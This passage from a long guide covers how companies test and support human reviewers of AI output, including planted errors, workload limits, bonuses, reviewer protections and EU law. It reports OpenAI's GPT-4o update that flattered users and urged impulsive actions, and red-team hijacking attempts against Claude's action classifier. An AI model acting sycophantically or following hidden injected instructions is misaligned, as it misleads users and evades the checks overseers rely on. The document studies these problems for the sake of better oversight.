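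People who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. The example team's screen should therefore put the result next to the evidence, such as the contents of the cart or the passage that supports a claim, and keep the agent's account of its work one click away. The team can test a new screen by giving it to half of the reviewers and comparing how many planted errors each half catches. Even if both halves catch the same number, a screen that saves time makes more items worth reviewing.

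### Distress and drifting ratings

Workload might also change which answers reviewers prefer, for example after weeks of rating distressing conversations. As with tight deadlines, the change could be similar for many reviewers, so averaging their ratings would not remove it. This is still a hypothesis with a proposed audit, and nobody has shown that it happens in training data.

To detect a drift in preferences, which planted errors would not reveal, the example team could mix the same few neutral comparisons into reviewers' work before and after a spell on distressing material. Colleagues on ordinary work would get the same comparisons at the same intervals. If only the choices of reviewers who had seen the distressing material moved in a common direction, the material would be a likely cause.

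### A load rule for the example team

At five minutes an item, 60 items take five hours. The example team could start with these limits:

- Reviewers judge at most 12 ordinary items an hour and 60 a day. A critical item that needs 15 minutes counts as three.
- A session lasts up to 40 minutes, followed by at least 10 minutes of rest or different work. Reviewers may stop sooner.
- The riskiest items come first in each session, except for planted errors and their matching sound items, which software still places at random.
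- When the queue grows, the central office removes the items least worth checking and reviews a random 5% of them. It does not raise the hourly limit.

Forty minutes is the top of the range that Buser suggests, and the other numbers are starting points. The team should reduce the load when any of these signs appears:

| Sign | Response |
| --- | --- |
| Over four weeks, reviewers catch at least 10 percentage points fewer planted errors in the second half of sessions than in the first | Shorten sessions to 30 minutes |
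| The team's four-week detection rate falls by at least five points from the previous four weeks | Cut the daily limit to 48 items for half of the reviewers, chosen by lot |
| A reviewer exceeds 12 items an hour or works through breaks on two days in a row | Reduce that reviewer's queue the same day |
| A reviewer reports distress | Move that reviewer to other material at once |

With 240 planted errors a week, chance alone would usually shift the detection rate by no more than six percentage points between the two halves of a session, and by no more than about four from one four-week period to the next. A fall in the rate could still come from a new model with subtler faults, so only half of the reviewers get the lower limit. Reviewers will check 1,200 fewer items a week as a result. If those with the lower limit then catch clearly more planted errors than the others, without raising more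 false alarms, the office should extend the limit to everyone.

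## Acting on the results

If the whole team's detection rate falls, a lighter workload may help. If one reviewer's rate is far below everyone else's, the company has to decide what to do about that person's future work and the defects they have already approved.

### A ladder of responses

The US federal rules in eCFR's *Proficiency Testing by Specialty and Subspecialty* set out what happens when laboratory staff who read cervical smears fail a test. Each reader judges ten test slides a year and needs 90% to pass. Someone who fails takes another ten-slide test within 45 days. After a second failure, the laboratory retrains the reader and re-examines every slide they judge until they pass a 20-slide test. After a third, the reader must stop reading smears immediately, and can resume only after completing 35 hours of training and passing another 20-slide test.

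Re-examining the slides protects patients immediately and lets the reader keep working. The ten-slide test is too short to be reliable. If each slide counts as right or wrong, a reader who is right 90% of the time will fail 26% of tests. *Regulatory Closure of Cervical Cytology Laboratories* (1997), from the US public health agency CDC, noted that nobody had yet determined whether annual tests could identify poor readers.

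A company can order second reviews on thin evidence, because a mistake costs only some reviewing time. It needs much better evidence before it takes someone off the work. The example team might use these steps:

| Response | When | What the company does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feedback | Every week | Shows reviewers the planted errors they missed and the sound items they wrongly flagged |
| Retraining | A reviewer catches fewer than 15 of 30 planted errors in five weeks | Trains the reviewer on the defects they missed, while a second person checks their approvals |
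| Change of task | The reviewer fails a separate test after retraining | Moves the reviewer to work they judge well |
| Re-review of past approvals | The test confirms the low rate, or a missed defect could still do serious harm | Searches the approvals most worth checking |
| Suspension of the gate | The team catches fewer than half of planted critical defects over four weeks | Holds items until someone else can judge them |

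A reviewer with a true detection rate of 70% would catch fewer than 15 of 30 only about 0.6% of the time. Among 40 such reviewers, someone would still be sent for retraining by chance about once every 20 weeks.

Feedback can backfire when defects are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which people looked for rare road hazards or abnormal blood cells. People became more reluctant to flag anything when they learned after each item whether they had been right, but not when they received no feedback. In a breast-screening experiment, summaries that exaggerated people's misses made them flag too much. The weekly report should therefore give true counts of both misses and false alarms.

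Before retraining reviewers, the company should ask them to judge the items they missed again, with plenty of time. If they find the defects this time, the problem is more likely to be attention or pace than skill. Reviewers who can't open the source that would reveal a defect need access to it. Training can also cover sound items that look suspicious. In *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with ‘targetless’ search training*, novices who learned to recognise safe objects became better at finding threats in simulated baggage, though this may not apply to reviewing text.

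Retrained reviewers should not be tested on the same stock of planted errors, because some of those errors may be unrealistic. Similarly, Riz à Porta and colleagues report that, under EU rules, many airports retrain screeners who miss too many projected threats and let them resume work only after a separate image test.

Items must still be reviewed when a gate is suspended. The CDC advises health officials to keep an up-to-date list of laboratories that could take over a closed laboratory's work. If the example team suspends one reviewer, the other 39 can each take about eight more items a week. If it suspends the whole gate, nobody could take over all 12,000 items, so it would have to delay most releases while experts judge the urgent items.

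### Finding defects already approved

Suppose a reviewer catches 24 of 60 planted errors (40%) in ten weeks. In that time they also judge 3,000 ordinary items, about 60 of which are defective. At that rate, they approve about 36 of the defective items, twice as many as an average member of the team would. The pooled estimate described earlier would put the reviewer's true rate nearer 50% and the number of approved defects nearer 30. If the true rate is 40%, the five-week rule has an 82% chance of exposing the problem after five weeks, when there are about 18 approved defects to look for instead of 36.

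With the usual false-alarm rate of 5%, the reviewer approves about 2,830 items in all. Reviewing them again would take 236 hours. A colleague with a 70% detection rate would find about 25 defects, so each defect found would take more than nine hours of reviewing.

The CDC says a complete re-review is rarely productive. Its example is a Rhode Island hospital that re-examined almost 30,000 smears in 1993 and found that its laboratory had been right in 99.4% of cases. But the other 0.6% is about 180 smears. High accuracy can also coexist with poor detection, since the reviewer who misses 60% of defects is still right about 98.7% of the items they approve.

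Two Irish reviews of individual radiologists' work show what a company gains and loses by rechecking only some of a reviewer's past work. *Review of Chest X-Rays and CT Scans at Louth Meath Hospitals* (2008), from the national health service (HSE), covered 5,835 chest X-rays and 67 CT scans and identified nine patients whose lung cancer was diagnosed late. The health service left out about 17,000 other examinations, such as those for fractures, because a serious mistake in them would very probably have come to light already, but all nine cancers had also come to light before the review began. In Kerry, a hospital reviewed 46,234 scans. The Irish Times' *Scan reading errors at Kerry hospital linked to four premature deaths* reports errors in almost 1,300 of them and serious harm to 11 patients. Few people would call that review a waste, even though it found one seriously harmed patient for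 every 4,200 scans.

The number of defects a search will find is therefore only half of the calculation. The company also needs to know how much harm it can still prevent. Nobody can undo the deletion of a database, but a company can still correct a report that people are using or remove a bad rating before the next training run. The reviewer's approvals might divide like this:

| Approved items | Number | Likely missed defects | Cost still avoidable per defect | Time to re-review | Time saved if a colleague finds 70% |
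| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Changes to live systems | 300 | 12 | 40 hours | 25 hours | 336 hours |
| Reports still in use | 900 | 12 | 10 hours | 75 hours | 84 hours |
| Answers nobody uses any more | 1,630 | 12 | 1 hour | 136 hours | 8 hours |

The company should re-review all the changes to live systems. Whether to re-review the reports is a close call, because defects that one person has missed are probably harder to find than average, and at a 60% detection rate the search would no longer save time. For the old answers, re-reviewing a small random sample is enough.

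The planted errors can narrow the search further. If the reviewer missed nearly all the invented sources but caught most wrong totals, the company should start with items that cite sources. The dates of the missed errors can also help. Suppose the reviewer caught 18 of the first 30 planted errors and only six of the last 30. The last five weeks then contain about two thirds of the missed defects, and checking them takes half as long as checking the whole period.

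A search of this kind cannot show what share of defects the reviewer missed. As CDC points out, only a random sample can, and the people checking it should work as they would in an ordinary review. They should take longer when the aim is to find defects.

It may also be better to test the current state of things than to re-check old work. The CDC prefers giving women a new smear test to re-reading their old slides, because a new test shows their current condition. Similarly, a company can run its latest tests on its live code, which may also reveal faults that other reviewers let through.

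### Bonuses based on golden questions

Some companies may prefer to prevent poor work by paying reviewers for accuracy. They can score reviewers with golden questions, which are items with known right answers, such as planted errors. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) studied how to base a bonus on golden questions in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*.

They use the principal–agent model from economics, in which one party pays another for work that it cannot fully observe. The reviewer decides how much effort to make by weighing the expected pay against the trouble. The company sees only the answers to the golden questions and estimates effort by maximum likelihood, choosing the level that makes those answers most probable. In one version, effort is the share of questions that a reviewer answers carefully, and the reviewer guesses the rest. A reviewer who gets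 48 of 60 two-way comparisons right then has an estimated effort of 60%, because careful answers to 60% of the questions and lucky guesses on half of the rest would make 80% of the answers correct.

The company pays a base amount W₀ to everyone and a bonus W_b to those whose estimated effort passes a test:

pay = W₀ + W_b if the estimate passes, and W₀ if it fails

A company that could observe effort directly would pay for the effort it wanted. With golden questions, a careful reviewer may miss the bonus through bad luck, and people who dislike risk need higher pay to accept that. Liu and colleagues prove that, under a well-chosen rule, the resulting loss shrinks at a rate of about 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of golden questions, and that no rule of this kind does better in the worst case. At that rate, going from 60 golden questions to 240 would leave 43% of the loss.

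The rate is slow because reviewers adjust their effort to the test. If a reviewer's effort were fixed, the chance of misjudging it would fall exponentially as the company asked more questions. But once careful work is almost certain to earn the bonus, a reviewer can ease off a little and still expect to pass. The company therefore has to keep the pass mark close to the score expected from the effort it wants, where luck still affects who passes.

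According to the theory, golden questions should have highly certain answers, since otherwise a thoughtful reviewer may fail by disagreeing. They should also resemble ordinary items, so that reviewers treat both alike. Liu and colleagues suggest using a reward model to find the comparisons with the most certain answers and having experts check them. On most of the six datasets they tried, the model matched the recorded preference in over 90% of the tenth of comparisons it rated most certain.

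The two criteria can conflict because the most certain comparisons are often the easiest. A reviewer could pass them all and still miss subtle defects. Someone who copies a language model's answers would probably pass too, since a similar model chose the questions. The estimate also treats every mistake as a lack of effort, which is unfair to a careful reviewer who lacks skill.

Liu and colleagues tested their golden questions on 90 people recruited through Prolific. Each person chose the safer of two answers in nine comparisons, two of which were golden. For half of the participants, the golden questions looked like the others. For the rest, they included an instruction to choose a particular answer. Everyone could earn a bonus worth half the base pay by getting both golden questions right.

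| Type of golden question | Accuracy on the other seven comparisons: people who got both golden questions right | People who got at least one wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary-looking | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| With an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The gap between careful and careless participants was 11 percentage points on the ordinary-looking questions and 7 on the others. With only 45 people in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance. Everyone could earn the bonus, so the experiment can't show whether bonuses improve accuracy.

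For *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015), Ho, Suri and colleagues offered 1,000 online workers 50 cents to find 20 planted typing errors in an article. Workers who could earn another dollar by finding enough errors found 1.3 more on average than those with no bonus. Workers who received the extra dollar whatever they found also averaged 1.3 more, but paying everyone cost more. Ho and colleagues think that workers with no stated target still feared their work would be rejected, and tried harder when they had more money to lose. Across four tasks, bonuses helped only where people who spent longer did better work. Before offering bonuses, a company can therefore check whether its slower reviewers catch more planted errors.

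### How bonuses go wrong

Reviewers can earn a bonus without becoming more accurate. They may share the answers to golden questions, which is easier when there are only a few. They may also reject more items overall. Suppose the example team pays a weekly bonus for catching at least five of six planted errors. An average reviewer has a 42% chance of earning it. They can raise that chance to 84% by lowering their threshold until they catch 88% of defects, but they will then wrongly flag 47 sound items a week instead of 15.

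The bonus should therefore weight false alarms by the harm they do. If a missed defect does as much harm as 15 false alarms, the reviewer's mistakes were originally equivalent to 42 false alarms a week. After the change they were equivalent to 58, so the bonus should be smaller.

Small samples also make a weekly bonus depend heavily on chance. A reviewer who catches 85% of defects would miss the bonus in 22% of weeks, while one who catches only half would earn it in 11%. A bonus based on several months of results, like the yearly one in Gujarat, would be fairer. Losing a bonus is easier to bear when the base pay covers the time that careful work takes.

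### Correcting for harsh reviewers

Two careful reviewers can give the same answer different scores because one is harsher. Educational testers have long had this problem with essay markers, and they use statistical models to correct for it. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2025), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, apply one of these, the many-facet Rasch model, to ratings of AI outputs:

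log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − δ − ρ − τ_k

P_k is the probability that a reviewer gives score k, and P_(k−1) is the probability of the next lower score. θ is the quality of the output, δ is the difficulty of doing well on the criterion, and ρ is the reviewer's harshness. τ_k shows how readily that reviewer moves up to score k, which helps identify reviewers who use only the middle of the scale.

If the only scores are approve and reject, and an average reviewer (ρ = 0) would approve an output 73% of the time, a harsh reviewer with ρ = 1 would approve it 50% of the time. The model estimates quality and harshness together from many ratings, so approval from a harsh reviewer counts for more.

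It can do this only if reviewers' work overlaps. If one group rates model A and another rates model B, nobody can tell whether low scores come from a harsh group or a bad model. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest having three to five people rate each output and mixing the groups.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish tried the method on ratings that 15 people had given to news summaries by 19 systems, including human writers. On the raw scores, a model trained on example summaries came top. After the correction, two models trained with human feedback overtook it, because some of their raters had been unusually harsh. The researchers call the result a proof of concept. The new ranking is also less secure because they fitted the statistical model to each system separately, and each fit may set its own zero point for harshness.

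The correction measures how harsh a reviewer is relative to the others. If every reviewer misses an invented source, the answer will get a high quality score, and if only one notices it, that reviewer may look harsh. The company can tell harsh reviewers from accurate ones by using planted errors and items known to be sound. The method is best for ratings used to train or compare models, because correcting a score does not undo an approval that has already taken effect.

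### When dropping a reviewer removes a view

On checkable items, a company can use each reviewer's measured rates to decide how much their verdicts should count, instead of dropping the lowest scorers. Even the reviewer with a 40% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate gives useful rejections. A rejection by this person raises the chance that an item is defective from 2% to 14%, compared with 22% for an average team member. Their approvals are worth little, since they lower the chance only to 1.3%. The company could keep this reviewer's rejections and have someone else check the approvals.

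Matters of preference have no answer key, and companies often score reviewers by how much they agree with others. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested three such methods on two datasets whose creators had already identified careless or dishonest participants ("spammers"). In one, 19 of the 123 people who rated the safety of chatbot conversations were spammers. In the other, 40 of the 207 online workers who answered questions about their work were spammers.

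Although 15 to 19% of participants were spammers, removing more than about 5% made the average answers less like those of the genuine participants. Most spammers answered much like everyone else. The few who stood out tended to repeat the same answer, but the detection methods worked best against random clicking. Someone who always gives the most popular answer agrees with colleagues more often than an honest dissenter does.

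A company could instead look for groups of people who disagree in a consistent way. *NUTMEG* (2025) presents a model that estimates a separate answer for each subgroup. In simulations, it recovered both the majority's and the minority's answers, even with a quarter as much data from the minority. It did poorly when too few minority members had rated an item. The same simulations showed that standard models can underrate good reviewers when groups really disagree.

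A sensible rule is to drop reviewers for failing items with checkable answers, giving nearly constant answers or contradicting themselves, but never for disagreement alone. Even dropping reviewers for inconsistency needs care, because removing the less consistent half of the raters in PluriHarms changed about 11% of the majority verdicts.

### Keeping, narrowing or replacing a human gate

If reviewers still miss most defects after these measures, the company has to ask whether people should do the job. Anthropic faced this question with Claude Code's permission prompts. After the study in which testers blocked 13.6% of dangerous commands and a classifier blocked 89%, Anthropic made the classifier the default for most individual and team plans.

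The classifier checks each action and aims to block those that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. After a block, Claude looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system returns to manual approval. The classifier is designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside party. A user who wants to take one of those actions has to leave automatic mode or run the command personally.

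One argument for the change is that users were already bypassing the old permission prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. People also seem to engage more with larger decisions, since they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of permission prompts. They will reject some plans as a matter of taste, so the 39% does not show that they are good at spotting dangerous ones.

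Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, made 720 attempts to hijack three Claude models with hidden instructions while the classifier was on, and none succeeded. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without the classifier, so most of the resistance comes from the models themselves.

The main argument against replacing people with a classifier is that a classifier's blind spot affects every user at once, and attackers can search for it. Updates can also create new gaps. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, it missed about 2% of the planted attacks it had previously caught. Without false-alarm rates, it is hard to know how much useful work either check prevents. The study also did not test requiring human approval only for a few serious actions.

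Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. Under the new default, people therefore review fewer actions, but they still review some. The advice is sensible because a serious mistake justifies a longer look, but nobody has shown that the same users catch more mistakes when asked less often. It also relies on users to recognise a high-stakes change in advance. An organisation can make this more dependable by adding its own commands to the list that the classifier must never approve.

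The example team can compare its options by estimating the review hours needed to find each defect. Suppose an automated check catches 89% of the team's defects and wrongly flags 5% of sound items. About 26 defects a week get past it. If reviewers catch 27% of those, as in the earlier calculation for defects that a classifier has missed, they will find seven a week. Reviewing everything the check passes would take about 930 hours, or roughly 130 hours per defect found. If half of the remaining defects are in the riskiest tenth of the items, reviewing only that tenth would take 93 hours, or about 26 hours per defect found.

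If each of these defects would take 40 hours to fix, the team should limit human review to the riskiest tenth of items. Reviewing the other nine tenths would take about 840 more hours and find three or four more defects, or roughly 240 hours of review per defect. The team should keep reviewing every item only if a defect missed in those nine tenths would typically take longer than that to fix, or if the automated check has not yet been shown to work on them. Replacing human reviewers altogether makes sense only if they find too few defects even among the riskiest items.

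A company that narrows or replaces a human review gate should continue planting errors to test the automated check, and have experts review a random sample of the outputs that the check passes. It also needs to keep enough reviewers in practice to resume the work if an update makes the check worse.

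## Giving reviewers authority, time and protection

A company can measure its reviewers carefully and still get little from them if managers ignore their rejections or suppliers drop them for working slowly. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a person who oversees an AI system needs four things:

| Requirement | Meaning | How a reviewer can lack it |
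| --- | --- | --- |
| Causal power | Being able to change what the system does or what follows from it | The stop button is broken, or nobody acts on the verdict |
| Epistemic access | Knowing enough about the risk and how to reduce it | The reviewer cannot open the source behind a claim |
| Self-control | Being able to choose an action and carry it through | The work is so dull that attention drifts, or the reviewer has hardly slept |
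| Fitting intentions | Wanting to reduce the risk, with due regard for other people's interests | The reviewer has a conflicting duty or stands to lose by objecting |

According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three requirements together make someone morally responsible for the outcome. A company therefore cannot fairly blame reviewers for missing a defect if it gave them no time to look for it. The argument is conceptual and doesn't specify how much of each requirement is enough. The four requirements are still a useful checklist, because a reviewer needs all of them at once.

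### Power to block

The example team rejects 168 of its 240 weekly defects. If managers overruled a quarter of all rejections, regardless of whether the items were defective, the team would stop only 126. Its effective detection rate would be about 53%, but the rate measured with planted errors would still be 70%, because planted errors measure only what reviewers notice.

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows how a warning can reach the people in charge without changing their decision. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had trained the model with an additional reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

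Before the launch, the standard tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy as the problem, and none of OpenAI's pre-launch tests measured it.

OpenAI acted on the users' feedback and released the update on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday 27 April the model was clearly behaving badly. It was flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

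The user trial was a weaker check than it seemed because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings used in training. A model trained to please users will tend to get good ratings from them. The testers were a more independent check, but OpenAI did not yet formally treat doubts about a model's behaviour as grounds for stopping a launch.

OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over issues such as deception, reliability or personality, even if user trials look good and the only evidence of a problem is indirect measurements or testers' judgement. It also said it would give hands-on testing more weight, test for sycophancy before launches and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. OpenAI did not specify in these commitments whose judgement is enough to block a launch or who may overrule it.

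OpenAI's account also leaves out how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well. Suppose one major update in ten has a serious fault, and testers feel uneasy about 60% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones. An update that made them uneasy would then have a 25% chance of a serious fault. That is too low to justify cancelling the update, but high enough to justify a few days of investigation. OpenAI had released only five major updates to GPT-4o in a year, so nobody could have measured the testers' record precisely.

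A reviewer's block on an individual item cannot be final either, because most of the items that the example team flags are sound. The product team needs a way to appeal, but a careless appeal process would undo much of the reviewers' work. A second reviewer with the same 70% detection rate who judged every blocked item independently would release about 50 of the 168 defects. An expert with more time and a 90% detection rate would release about 17.

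The central office should send appeals to experts. A named person outside the product team should have to sign and give a reason for any decision to overrule a reviewer on a critical defect. If a review runs out of time, the software should hold the item, since reviewers have little power if an unfinished review counts as approval.

Paperwork can also discourage people from using their authority. Sterz and colleagues point out that people who must file a report whenever they override an AI system may let a bad output pass to avoid justifying themselves. The example team could ask for a one-line reason for approvals of critical items as well as for rejections, so that neither verdict is easier.

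### Time, facts and clear rules

The best available source on contractors' conditions is *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), which is part of the Communications Workers of America, and the campaign group TechEquity. The two groups surveyed 160 data workers in the United States between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. Many respondents rated search results or AI answers, but some did other work, such as content moderation.

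Both groups campaign for better conditions, and they recruited people through social media and workers' networks, so unhappy workers were probably more likely to respond. Some figures also conflict, with the share of respondents who are independent contractors given as both 23% and 19%. The survey is good evidence that the problems exist at several large suppliers, but not of how common each one is across the industry.

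| Respondents' experience | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Found the standards for staying in good standing completely clear | 14% |
| Never received tasks for which they lacked adequate training | 13% |
| Had to meet estimated times for tasks | 69% |
| Had been suspended at some point | 31% |
| Had no mental health support from their employer | 62% |

More than half of the workers given estimated times said the estimates were often too short to do the task accurately. One worker at the supplier Telus described having five minutes to check videos of up to three hours for rule violations, which is too little time for even a skilled and willing reviewer to watch a video that long.

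Workers also complained that they could not learn from their mistakes because some suppliers rejected tasks without explanation. One respondent, a business specialist, said that someone without that expertise had marked down their work. The worker said managers discouraged appeals and advised doing more tasks to raise the average score.

According to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, Google used to encourage its raters to skip content they lacked the expertise to judge. In late 2024 it began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. This saves specialists' time, but a rating based only on those parts may hide a serious error in the rest of the answer.

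The example team's review screen should therefore have a third button, "cannot judge", which sends the item to a specialist and prompts the reviewer to enter what is missing. The office should count these items separately, because detection rates would look better than they are if reviewers could skip difficult planted errors without affecting their scores. If many reviewers say they lack access to the same database, the office should give them access before retraining anyone.

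Reviewers may also need to see the AI system's input. Sterz and colleagues argue that understanding the input can matter as much as understanding the output. For example, a summary may read well but omit the most important paragraph in the source.

Reviewers must also be able to take extra time without losing pay. If a tenth of the example team's items needed 15 minutes instead of five, the team would need 200 hours a week on top of its usual 1,000. The company would have to pay for those hours or review fewer items.

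### Attention and secure work

Sterz and colleagues count severe lack of sleep and unavoidable boredom as losses of self-control. Limits on sessions and daily items address boredom, but they do little for someone who has to compete for work at night. Krista Pawloski, who works on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, told the survey's researchers that well-paid jobs sometimes appeared in the middle of the night, so workers left their computers on and started at 3 am. Two thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30% received pay for time when no tasks were available.

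Reporting from 2026 describes similar uncertainty among better-qualified contractors. Bianet interviewed a communications expert it calls Victoria, who was on a project for a leading AI laboratory. After the number of workers tripled, Victoria's paid work fell from 20 hours a week to three hours over the last two weeks. Instructions kept changing, and team leaders rarely answered questions about them. Another contractor, who worked for the Russian company Yandex, had spent two years on a project when all 30 team members received an email saying it was over.

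When reviewers' work ends suddenly, it is also difficult to judge them fairly, and a company that replaces its reviewers every few months will rarely know which of them were good. Victoria left after a little over two months. At six planted errors a week, a reviewer would have judged about 50 in that time, far too few for a reliable individual score.

Distressing material also strains attention. In the survey, 70% of respondents said their employer had asked them to sign a consent form for sensitive content. Most of the workers said they could opt out or move to another project, but 11% said they would lose their job if they refused to sign. One worker at Telus feared that opting out would mean having no tasks. Tahlia Kirk, a technical writer at Accenture, suggested limiting workers to between six months and a year in such roles, then giving them other work at the same pay.

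The suppliers' model suits some people. El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei* describes Tasha Kozak, a school social worker in Florida who earns as much from 20 hours a week training AI through Mercor as from a 40-hour week in the main job. Many survey respondents also valued working from home and choosing their hours, and some had disabilities or caring responsibilities that ruled out ordinary jobs. Several wanted to stay if the pay and conditions improved.

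Pawloski said that platforms explain little about suspensions because they don't want to help scammers. The concern is reasonable, because many online workers paste in answers from language models. But a supplier can tell a worker which rule it thinks they broke without revealing how it found out.

Bianet reports that in April 2026 Scale AI agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims over contractors' employment status, unpaid waiting time, screen monitoring and psychological harm. Surge AI faces claims of wage theft and of wrongly treating workers as independent contractors. These disputes show that the complaints extend beyond one survey, but neither a settlement nor an unproven claim establishes that a company broke the law.

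### Safety in saying no

A reviewer who has power, time and knowledge can still approve a defect to avoid trouble. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a hiring manager who must pick the best candidates and also guard against unfairness in the AI system that ranks them. If the only remedy for unfairness is to interview people the system ranks lower, the two duties conflict. Giving the duty to guard against unfairness to someone else removes the conflict.

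Fear of losing work is harder to remove, especially when reviewers work for a supplier that depends on one client. *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) reports that the outsourcing firm Sama made more than 1,000 workers in Nairobi redundant after Meta gave notice that it was ending its contract with the firm. A Swedish newspaper had recently revealed that Meta's smart glasses were capturing intimate recordings. One worker told Arends that the task queue emptied on the night the story appeared, and that a hunt for the leakers followed.

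Workers said Sama had blamed the newspaper story for the lost contract. Meta's reasons are not established, and the main account comes from one anonymous worker and several colleagues. But even without proof of retaliation, reviewers elsewhere can become cautious if they believe that speaking up could end everyone's contract.

The survey describes a milder version of the problem, in which a former Outlier worker was suspended without pay for three months over an alleged breach of community guidelines. The worker had no formal way to appeal, and the suspension ended only when a friendly manager intervened. The worker suspected that automated software had flagged them by mistake.

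The example team's company could give reviewers these protections, and write them into its contracts with suppliers:

- The company states the reason for a suspension within two working days and pays the reviewer until someone else has heard an appeal.
- Reviewers get four weeks' notice, or four weeks' pay, when a project ends.
- Nobody may end a reviewer's work because of a rejection. Poor performance means a low detection rate or too many false alarms, measured on items with known answers.
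- Confidentiality agreements let reviewers report safety problems to the central office, the board and regulators.
- The board sets the review budget for a year at a time, so that a product team cannot shrink it after a run of rejections.

These terms cost money when a project ends early, and they slow the removal of a reviewer who cheats. But the company can immediately stop using the verdicts of a reviewer it suspects of cheating, and keep paying that person while it investigates.

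### Planning for overseers who fail

Protection makes honest review possible, but some overseers will still be careless, incompetent or compromised. One response, borrowed from democratic theory, is to design the system without assuming that overseers can be trusted. Democracies limit terms of office, divide power and let courts overturn decisions because officials may not be good, and these safeguards give citizens better reasons to trust the system as a whole.

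The proposal applies this idea to AI through six principles:

| Principle | Application to human oversight |
| --- | --- |
| Justification | An institution shows that its overseers can do the job before it relies on them |
| Fixed terms | Outside auditors change periodically, so that they depend less on repeat business |
| Collective decisions | Several people decide, so that one dishonest or biased person matters less |
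| Limited powers | Separate bodies check one another |
| Appeals and liability | People harmed by a decision can challenge it, and negligent overseers may have to answer for it |
| Openness | The institution publishes how oversight works and how overseers perform in tests |

The proposal distinguishes overseers who help make a decision, such as a reviewer at an approval gate, from those who correct it afterwards, such as an auditor. It intends fixed terms and limited powers only for the second group, so it gives more direct support for replacing auditors than for moving reviewers between teams.

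Its weakest point is competence, because fixed terms cause a loss of knowledge, as any rotation does, and groups can amplify their members' errors. The principles come from political theory, were designed mainly for public institutions, and have no experimental support.

At the example team's usual rates, one reviewer catches 70% of defects and wrongly rejects 5% of sound items. If three reviewers judged independently, a majority vote would catch 78% of defects and wrongly reject only 0.7% of sound items. A panel takes three times as much reviewer time, and shared blind spots would make it less effective. If one veto were enough to reject an item, the three would catch 97% of defects but wrongly reject 14% of sound items. The veto is probably the better rule for a command that could delete customer data.

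### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act legally requires some of these conditions, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. According to the National Law Review, the high-risk areas include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure.

Article 14 concerns the design of the system. Its provider must make it possible for people to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

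- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene or bring the system to a safe stop.

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, at least two people must also confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Some exceptions apply for law enforcement and border control.

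The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk as defined in the Act. They must also keep any automatic logs under their control for at least six months, and tell workers and their representatives before using such a system at work.

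Sterz and colleagues find that these articles cover causal power, epistemic access and self-control fairly well but contain little about fitting intentions. Neither article sets a minimum detection rate or stops a product team from paying the people who oversee its own system. Sterz and colleagues expect that courts will have to decide what "effective" means, with technical standards as a partial guide.

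The duties also leave out many of the reviewers discussed here. Article 14 concerns oversight of a system in use, so it does not directly protect a contractor who compares chatbot answers for training. An engineer who approves an agent's code changes is covered only if the system is classed as high-risk.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start for the listed high-risk uses on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late:

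| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
| --- | --- |
| Listed uses, such as hiring and credit assessment | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products already under EU safety law, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market by those dates are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. The same regulation softened a separate duty on training, so companies now have to take measures to help staff who work with AI understand it well enough, rather than ensure that they do.

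### American commitments

In the United States, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have voluntarily agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and each company aims to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance by the same date.

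According to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*, the accord behind these promises seems to have no legal force. The commitments concern model safety, and Reuters mentions no requirement to test human reviewers. The companies will also hire their own auditors, the arrangement that produced so many false reports in Gujarat. A board committee could reduce that problem by choosing the auditor, fixing the fee in advance and paying a second firm for back-checks.

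### Records an outsider should ask for

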